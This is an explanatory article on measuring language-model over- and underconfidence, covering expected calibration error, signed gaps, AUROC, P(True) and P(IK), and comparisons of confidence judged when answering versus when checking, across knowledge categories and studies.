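# Measuring over- and underconfidence of language models across knowledge categories

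## What it means for a language model to be over- or underconfident

A language model's confidence in an answer is the indication it gives of how likely the answer is to be right, either as a probability or as a yes or no. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. For example, if a model gives 90% confidence for each of a hundred answers and 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If 97 are right, it is underconfident by 7 percentage points.

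Most of the vocabulary for describing over- and underconfidence comes from psychologists' studies of people. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave probabilities for their own answers and forecasts. Weather forecasters were well calibrated, but in most other tasks people overestimated how much they knew. Developers rarely publish equivalent figures for language models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but nothing on whether confidence matched accuracy.

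### Where to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is its output probabilities. A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probabilities of the letters A to D. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the token "true" as the model's confidence in that answer.

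Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This works even with systems that return only text, but the numbers tend to be coarse and high. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or above. When the same models were allowed to skip questions and were penalized for wrong answers, they skipped 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of 90 or more.

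The third approach measures confidence by how often the model repeats the same answer, rather than by the confidence it states. The experimenter runs the same question several times with some randomness and calculates the share of runs that agree with the most common answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this method under its usual name, self-consistency. If seven out of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7, but getting that figure takes ten times as much computation as a single run.

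These three measures can disagree even about whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. They kept every answer fixed and changed only the text that came before it when they read the token probabilities. After the bare question, the average token confidence was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. After the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability, the average for the same answers was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. A report that a model is underconfident therefore means little unless we know how its confidence was measured.

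### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is on average. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

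Suppose two models each answer seven out of ten questions correctly. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second assigns 40% to each right answer and 20% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold between those two values would filter out all three errors. But it is very poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 34% and its accuracy is 70%.

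A real model can be overconfident and still discriminate between its correct and incorrect answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) plots results for an older model, GPT-3.5, that was overconfident on multiple-choice questions despite an AUROC of 0.778. Calibration and discrimination are also distinct from knowledge. A model can learn more and become worse calibrated, as the figures below on instruction tuning illustrate.

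### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is the standard plot of calibration. It groups answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. A model can also be underconfident when its stated confidence is low and overconfident when it is high, in which case the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

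Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence. The table shows this calculation for two invented models that each give 100 answers with the same confidence but different accuracy.

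| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy, model A | Accuracy, model B | Absolute difference (both) | Weighted by bin size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10 for both models, even though model A is overconfident in every bin and model B is underconfident in every bin. The formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

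*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It scored the probabilities of all four options on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The larger Qwen3 model's ECE rose from 0.040 before tuning to 0.137 afterward in its ordinary chat format. The smaller Gemma 3 model's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421, even though its accuracy improved from 49% to 58%.

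Besides not distinguishing overconfidence from underconfidence, ECE depends on the number of bins. For a confidence score that Ghosh and colleagues extracted from their models' internal states, ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, on the same data. A model can also get a low ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as the 70% model above does. The Brier score, often reported alongside ECE, is harder to lower this way. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a model minimises its expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

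With confidence sorted into bins, the Brier score splits into parts that correspond roughly to the two properties above:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the separate bins spreads around the overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last term does not depend on confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbal confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbal confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. Agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, which gave it the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. The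 models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, but a larger model could get a low ECE in the same way, because the effect follows from how ECE is calculated.

### The direction of the error

The remedy for the missing sign is simple. Take the average confidence over a set of answers and subtract the accuracy:

signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Model A in the table has an average confidence of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.64, so its gap is +0.10. Model B has the same average confidence but an accuracy of 0.84, so its gap is −0.10.

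This measure, too, comes from the psychology of judgement. Lichtenstein and colleagues complained in their 1976 review that none of the calibration measures then in use distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, credit the signed difference to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) used it again in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, an experiment in which 71 people answered 200 general-knowledge questions. The average gap was +0.10, and 66 of the 71 people were overconfident.

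Their instructions to participants included a made-up respondent, Baruch, who shows how a signed gap of zero can hide miscalibration. Baruch answers 100 questions and gets 72 right. His average confidence is also 0.72, so his signed gap is zero. But he is right on 60% of the answers to which he gives 50% confidence, and on only 80% of those to which he gives 100%. His underconfidence at the low level cancels his overconfidence at the high level in the signed gap, but not in his ECE, which is 0.12 if each confidence level he uses is a bin.

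The signed gap is the weighted sum over bins of confidence minus accuracy, and ECE is the same sum with the absolute value of each bin's difference. ECE is therefore never smaller than the absolute value of the gap, and the two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. If ECE is much larger, overconfidence in some bins is cancelling underconfidence in others when the gap is computed. Signed variants of ECE, which measure the two directions separately, can locate these errors.

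*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures the signed gap between stated confidence and accuracy in 11 commercial and open models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, because ECE doesn't show whether a model is over- or underconfident. Across its question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a gap of +9 points.

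### What each error costs

Overconfidence leads people to act on wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to legal research, where models have supplied invented court decisions without any sign of doubt. Underconfidence does less visible harm, because it leads users to discard correct answers or spend time rechecking them. If a system withholds low-confidence answers, an underconfident model also causes it to withhold many correct ones.

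*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the harms of overconfidence and underconfidence. In the experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph came from, saw an AI suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Only the displayed confidence differed between groups, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%.

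| Average confidence displayed | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | – | 7.2 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | – | 83% | 6.5 points |

An error of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit, and underconfidence did at least as much harm as overconfidence. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants that the AI's confidence was too high or too low. About three quarters then recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of the correct ones, so the collaboration went no better. Guessing cities is a low-stakes task, and the relative harm of the two errors would surely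 differ in a hospital. Still, the result counts against treating underconfidence as the safe error.

Overconfidence and underconfidence cause similar problems when no person is reading the model's answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they affect an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, when it can either answer from memory or look something up. An overconfident agent skips searches and calculations it needs, while an underconfident one uses extra time and computation by calling tools for questions it could have answered alone.

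Overconfidence and underconfidence call for opposite corrections, so a useful measurement must first establish which one a model shows. It must also specify when the model judges an answer, because confidence changes with how the answer is presented. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own earlier reply, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on the method, than when they presented the same answer as the user's. A model's confidence while answering may differ just as much from its confidence while checking a finished answer.

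Measured over- or underconfidence also depends on the category of knowledge tested. The +9 points reported by Michael and colleagues is an average over very different question sets. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and school-level reading comprehension. Opposite errors can cancel when such sets are pooled, so the average may not reflect how over- or underconfident the models were on any one set.

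## Collecting a judgement when the model answers and another when it checks

To find out whether a model's confidence changes between answering and checking, an experimenter has to collect both judgements about the same answer. The procedure is short:

1. Ask the question. Record the answer and a generation-time judgement, for example by asking for the model's best short answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that it is right.
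2. Freeze the answer. Store its exact wording, and keep it even if the model would answer differently on a second try.
3. Open a fresh context that contains nothing from the first exchange. Show the question with the frozen answer, ask for the probability from 0 to 100 that this answer is correct, and tell the model not to write a new one. The reply is the verification-time judgement.
4. Grade the frozen answer against a reference answer, without looking at either judgement.

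Suppose an experimenter asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney" with 85% confidence. When asked in a fresh context to check that answer, the model gives it a 30% chance of being correct. The grader marks the answer wrong. The experimenter records one row for the question: geography, 85%, 30%, wrong.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses nearly this design with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and gave its confidence in the same reply, and a second call then estimated the probability that the fixed answer was true. The grading had to be corrected because it had marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. One question, about the origin of French fries, was dropped because it had no agreed answer. Each right answer marked wrong lowers measured accuracy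 and so makes the model look more overconfident. Four such mistakes in 99 questions add 4 percentage points to the signed gap. If one knowledge category has more answers with several acceptable spellings than another, strict grading alone could produce an apparent category effect.

### P(IK) and P(True)

Both judgements come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly raw text predictors without assistant training. P(True) is the model's judgement of whether a finished answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone.

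The models needed training to produce P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the new output learned to predict the share of answers that would be right. On unseen questions from the same trivia collection, it was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

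After training on trivia alone, P(IK) did much worse on other kinds of question, where it was often badly calibrated and usually underconfident. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, P(IK) was low for almost every passage, and its AUROC was only 0.606. Training on four kinds of task fixed the problem on LAMBADA. But on school maths problems, which were in neither training set, the broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

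P(IK) might also just measure how hard a question looks. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and different training texts, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on the others. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but each model's average was only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right.

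P(True) needs no training, only a prompt that offers "true" and "false" as lettered options. It was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but was much better with 20. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged their own answers less well than answers from smaller models. This makes sense because a model's own wrong answers are ones it rates as plausible. Checking in the paired procedure is therefore harder than ordinary marking, where someone else made the mistakes.

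### Why the two judgements can differ without either being wrong

In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, a model has to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number at random will be right about three times in four, so its confidence should be 75% before it answers. Once it has written "51", its confidence should be 100%, because 51 is 3 × 17. The two judgements differ by 25 points, but each was correct when the model made it.

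Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the distinction as two conditional probabilities:

confidence before = P(correct | question)

confidence after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

One method trains a model to state its confidence before and after it answers. The target for the first judgement is the share of sampled attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether this particular attempt succeeded. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this training cut expected calibration error (ECE) on a maths test by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for confidence only once.

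A difference between the two judgements on a single question is thus no sign of error. But if their means over a large category clearly differ, at least one of the judgements is miscalibrated in that category. The probability of being right before answering is the average, over all the answers the model might give, of the probability of being right afterwards. If both judgements are calibrated, both means should match the model's accuracy in the category.

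### Before the answer or together with it

Asking for confidence before the answer takes little compute, since the experimenter needs only a number, and it suits systems that must decide whether to search for information before they answer. However, the judgement then concerns the model's chance of success in general rather than the particular answer that the grader will mark. Asking for confidence together with the answer avoids this problem, but answering seems to raise confidence, at least in older models.

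The evidence comes from *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which uses Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, a method borrowed from psychology. The researchers showed a model ten multiple-choice questions and asked it to estimate, without answering any, how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. They asked for the ten answers in a separate prompt. The fairest comparison is with a quiz-like prompt in which the model answered the ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level.

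Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, ECE fell from 24.7 to 14.5 points for Llama 3 70B, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The text of the paper credits GPT-4o with a 58.4% cut relative to ordinary prompting. The results for the separate subjects show that this figure belongs to Claude, and that GPT-4o's was about 43%.) The averages hide a split between hard and easy material:

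| Model | Expert level, asked together | Expert level, asked separately | College biology, asked together | College biology, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6 | 16.8 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50.2 | 16.1 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 15.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

All figures are ECE in percentage points, and the expert columns average the three subjects. College biology was easy for these models, which were right around 90% of the time. At that accuracy, overconfidence can add at most 10 points to ECE, so much of the 17 points for Llama and Claude must be underconfidence. Collecting confidence separately from the answer lowered it on both easy and hard questions. This corrected overconfidence where it existed, but made the models underconfident where their confidence had been about right.

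In a small test with open-ended questions, GPT-4o went from overconfident to underconfident. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its average confidence fell from 78% to 25% in the answer-free condition while its accuracy stayed at 36%, so the signed gap went from +42 points to −11. One of the published figures is wrong, though, because Xu and colleagues also report an ECE of 6 points for that condition, and ECE can't be smaller than the absolute gap.

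Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer keeps the model from assessing its confidence, so it defaults to a standard high number, but they haven't tested this explanation. The method has a further drawback for measurements by category. Each count out of ten covers a group of questions, so every group has to come from a single category, and there is no way to tell which questions the model was too sure about.

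### A number, a yes or no, or a token probability

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works with every system, and the same request can go into both the answering and checking prompts. However, as described earlier, models tend to give a few round, high values. A yes-or-no judgement is simpler and lets us count confident mistakes directly, but it treats 51% and 99% confidence as the same. The token probability of "true" distinguishes them, if the model's provider makes token probabilities available.

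The judgement must take the same form when the model answers and when it checks. The probability of the answer's own tokens needs no extra computation, but it isn't comparable with P(True). A model that is certain who the first US president was still has to divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrasings, while P(True) involves only two options. If token probability were used at answering and P(True) at checking, confidence would appear to rise even if the model's assessment hadn't changed.

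The form of a judgement can easily affect ECE more than its timing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had Qwen3 30B judge the same answers, all four options of each MMLU question, in three ways. Its ECE was 0.19 with P(True), 0.68 with stated percentages and 0.57 with a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In the studies below that ask for a stated percentage both when the model answers and when it checks, ECE changes by about 0.2 at most.

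In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and collected a different form of confidence judgement at each stage. The generation-time judgement was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled on a separate set of questions to minimise ECE. For verification, they showed each model its answer in a separate pass and asked for one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The later judgement separated right answers from wrong ones less well. But when the models could decline to answer, it helped predict which questions they declined, even after Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for the token probability, so it contains information that the earlier judgement lacks. Because the two judgements differed in both timing and form, the later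 one's poorer discrimination could come from when it was collected or from the coarse ten-phrase scale.

### The same conversation or a new one

Asking in the same conversation reproduces what happens when a user types "are you sure?", so it is the natural choice for studying how a chatbot behaves in use. But it also keeps the earlier confidence figure in the context, so the model can repeat it. The procedure above uses a fresh context to prevent this.

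Even in a fresh context, the prompt can attribute the answer to the model by calling it "your answer", or leave the source open by calling it "a proposed answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tend to favour their own answers, so "a proposed answer" is the better default for the paired procedure. Comparing results from both wordings shows how much a model favours an answer presented as its own.

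### With or without reasoning

If the model is allowed to reason while checking, it will often solve the question again. High confidence then means that the second attempt agreed with the first, so the experimenter is measuring self-consistency with two samples. This is a sensible way to check a calculation, but there is little to work out for a date or a name, so the extra reasoning mostly adds computation.

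Forbidding reasoning makes the second judgement quicker and easier to compare with the first. Telling a current reasoning model not to solve the problem may not be enough, because it can work through the problem in hidden reasoning before it writes the number. If the system has a reasoning-effort setting, the experimenter should keep it the same for both judgements. Otherwise the effect of thinking longer will be mistaken for the effect of seeing the answer.

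The experimenter also has to decide whether to show the checker the whole solution or only its last line. A whole solution gives the model steps to inspect, but those steps also form an argument for the answer, which may be one reason checking sometimes makes confidence estimates worse.

### Confidence before and after solving, across domains and languages

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) compared confidence judgements made before and after answering in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first prompt showed a problem, asked the model how likely it was to solve it, from 0 to 100%, and told it not to try yet. The model then worked through the problem in writing. The last prompt showed the problem with the model's answer and asked for the probability, as a percentage, that the answer was correct, again without re-solving the problem. The English material was 750 trivia questions, 500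 maths problems from an online forum and 400 logic riddles.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
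| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Calibration hardly changed on trivia, presumably because a recalled name gives the model little to check. The clearest gain was for Claude in maths. Before it attempted the problems, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing those it would get right from those it would get wrong, but afterwards its confidence distinguished them well.

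Claude's logic results went the other way on both measures. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can produce false certainty, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the table can't confirm this. Claude may also have been judging some solutions that were cut off, because Kale capped every output at 450 tokens, which is short for a worked logic riddle.

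An earlier paper makes the reversal harder to interpret. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, July 2026) reported before-and-after figures for the same two models in three similar domains, but in that paper Claude's ECE on logic improved, from 0.34 to 0.27. The paper describes broader question sets, three per domain, yet 22 of its 24 ECE and AUROC figures for these models match the October ones after rounding. The two exceptions are both ECEs on logic. It's hard to see how different questions could produce so many identical results. The October Brier score also got worse, from 0.316 to 0.456, which supports the October ECE figures, and Claude's AUROC on logic fell in both papers. The loss of discrimination therefore looks better supported than the loss of calibration, but neither should count for much until someone repeats the experiment.

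The July paper also covers five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Across three domains, their ECE was lower after answering than before in 14 of 15 cases and unchanged in the other, and AUROC rose in all 15, mostly by 2 to 6 points. But the prompts differed in more than timing. The one before the answer included an instruction to think about the number of steps and possible ways to fail, while the one afterwards was simply a request for a number. Kale also balanced the question sets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. This has little effect on a before-and-after comparison on the same questions, but it changes the model's accuracy, so it is unsuitable for measuring a signed gap.

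The October study goes on to ask whether confidence suffers from a change of language or from a lack of knowledge. Kale translated all three English sets into Marathi, a language of western India. ECE changed by at most about 0.05. Then three native speakers wrote 201 new questions about regional events from Marathi news outlets, and calibration was far worse:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
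|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

On the local questions, the ECE of confidence judgements made before answering was twice as high as on English trivia for GPT-5.4 and five times as high for Claude. Unlike on trivia, seeing the answer helped considerably, so checking can help with factual recall. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in more ways than locality. For example, native speakers graded the answers to the local questions by hand and could give partial credit.

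Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers into gaps in knowledge, invented facts and faulty reasoning. The change in confidence from before answering to afterwards didn't differ reliably between the three kinds of mistake, but the level of confidence did. For invented facts, average confidence was 84% before answering and still 76% afterwards.

### When checking beats the answer's own probability

A verification-time judgement requires an extra call, so it should improve on what the model's answer probabilities already provide. Phalod tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (May 2026), using five small open models and two multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Phalod computed the average log-probability per token for each option, converted these averages into probabilities that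 add up to 1, and took the most probable option as the answer and its probability as the baseline confidence. Phalod then gave the same model the question with this answer and used P(True) as the verification-time judgement.

| Questions | Model | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, self-check | ECE, answer probability | ECE, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.134 | 0.064 |
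| ARC-Challenge | Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.119 | 0.272 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.166 | 0.239 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.080 | 0.538 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.383 | 0.339 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.075 | 0.307 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.123 | 0.351 |
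| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.040 | 0.591 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.399 | 0.340 |

On the science questions, the self-check separated right from wrong answers much better than the answer probability did for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. To keep its error rate at or below 10%, Qwen 7B could answer only 1% of the questions when they were selected by answer probability, but 46% when they were selected by self-check. On the misconception questions, only Qwen 7B clearly gained from the self-check. TinyLlama's AUROC there was 0.363, so its confidence was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Phalod suggests that a self-check may detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though the two question sets differ in too many ways to prove this.

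Size doesn't explain the pattern, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill is slightly larger than Qwen 7B and its discrimination didn't improve on either set. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill and TinyLlama each got only 28% of the science questions right, which is close to guessing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill may have done poorly mainly because Phalod's method scored the options directly, while the model is built to reason at length before it answers.

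Phalod also compared the self-check with a stronger baseline, the total log-probability of each option without the adjustment for length, which also requires no extra computation. On TruthfulQA, this baseline had a higher AUROC than the self-check for all five models (0.742 against 0.667 for Qwen 7B). On ARC-Challenge, the self-check still had the higher AUROC for Phi-2 and the two Qwen models. The comparison isn't strictly paired, because the option with the highest total log-probability is sometimes different from the model's original answer, and Phalod scored the baseline on that option.

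When the direction of the error matters, ECE is as important as AUROC, and the two often conflict. The self-check made Qwen 7B far better at ranking its science answers but raised its ECE from 0.166 to 0.239. A check can therefore be well worth running to decide which answers to withhold, even if its probabilities are less well calibrated than the model's original ones. TinyLlama's ECE of 0.591 on TruthfulQA must be mostly overconfidence, because with an accuracy of 26.5%, underconfidence can account for at most 0.265 of it.

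## Turning the judgements into signed scores

TinyLlama's accuracy was so low that its large calibration error had to be overconfidence, but ECE usually doesn't show the direction of the error. A signed score does so at any accuracy, and for yes-or-no judgements it can be calculated from only four counts.

### Overconfidence and conservativeness rates

Every graded answer with a yes-or-no judgement falls into one of four cells:

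| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | a | b |
| Wrong | c | d |

With N answers in total, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, define three rates:

overconfidence rate = c / N

conservativeness rate = b / N

alignment = (a + d) / N

The three add up to 1, and the difference between the first two is the signed gap. To see why, count each confident judgement as a confidence of 1 and each unsure one as 0. Mean confidence is then (a + c) / N, while accuracy is (a + b) / N, so:

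signed gap = (a + c) / N − (a + b) / N = (c − b) / N = overconfidence rate − conservativeness rate

A refusal fits none of the four cells, so scores that count refusals need extra ones.

Ni and colleagues asked five models to answer factual questions and say in the same reply whether they were certain. Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. Each signed gap in the table is the difference between the two unrounded rates.

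| Model | Natural Questions: overconf. | Conserv. | Signed gap | HotpotQA: overconf. | Conserv. | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.710 | 0.001 | +0.709 | 0.801 | 0.003 | +0.798 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.549 | 0.016 | +0.533 | 0.456 | 0.023 | +0.433 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.444 | 0.035 | +0.410 | 0.563 | 0.014 | +0.548 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.379 | 0.056 | +0.323 | 0.275 | 0.038 | +0.237 |
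| GPT-4 | 0.367 | 0.046 | +0.321 | 0.393 | 0.056 | +0.337 |

All five models were heavily overconfident on both sets. They are old, so the figures are more useful for showing how the scores behave than for judging current systems.

The identity is also useful for checking published numbers. Ni and colleagues report Llama 2's accuracy on HotpotQA as 11.68% in one table and 11.86% in another. The model was certain of 55.16% of its answers, and its overconfidence and underconfidence rates differ by 43.30 points, so the correct accuracy must be 55.16 − 43.30 = 11.86%.

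Alignment doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In one variant of the experiment, Ni and colleagues challenged each answer after the model had given it and then collected a new judgement, so the verification was leading. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's overconfidence rate fell from 38% to 10%, and its conservativeness rate rose from 6% to 37%. The signed gap went from +0.32 to −0.27, a change from net overconfidence to net underconfidence, while alignment fell only from 57% to 53%.

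Alignment can improve while overconfidence gets worse. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to name the parents of celebrities and then, in a second set of questions, to name a child of each parent. The second task is much harder because the parents are mostly obscure, and accuracy dropped from 58% to 13%. Alignment rose from 62% to 68%, and Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge their knowledge better on less familiar questions. But the signed gap also rose, from +0.19 to +0.30. Because the model gave so few right answers, it had few chances to be wrongly unsure, and the conservativeness rate fell from 9% to under 1%. In general, the conservativeness rate can't exceed accuracy, and the overconfidence rate can't exceed one minus accuracy.

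### What a yes or no leaves out

A more serious problem is that a signed gap from yes-or-no judgements can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that gives an answer a 70% chance of being right can sensibly label it "correct" if it has to choose. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every history answer 70% and every law answer 30%, and labels an answer "correct" whenever the probability is above 50%. It labels all its history answers "correct", but only 70% are right, so its gap in history is +0.30. It labels none of its law answers "correct", but 30% are right, so its gap in law is −0.30. The model therefore appears overconfident in history and underconfident in law.

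The same thing happens when an experimenter uses a threshold to convert probabilities into yes or no. In their second paper, Ni and colleagues tested four models on Natural Questions. All four were overconfident when they answered "certain" or "uncertain" in words, with gaps from +0.22 to +0.51, but underconfident when the researchers applied a threshold to their token probabilities, with gaps from −0.07 to −0.20.

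Much of that reversal comes from the threshold. Ni and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best alignment on a separate fifth of the questions. Llama 2 got 30% of its answers right, so marking every answer unsure would already have given 70% alignment. The chosen threshold marked 88% of the answers unsure and gave 73% alignment. A negative gap was almost guaranteed, whatever the model's probabilities. If probabilities are available, it's better to calculate the gap directly from them and use the two rates only for judgements that the model itself gave as yes or no.

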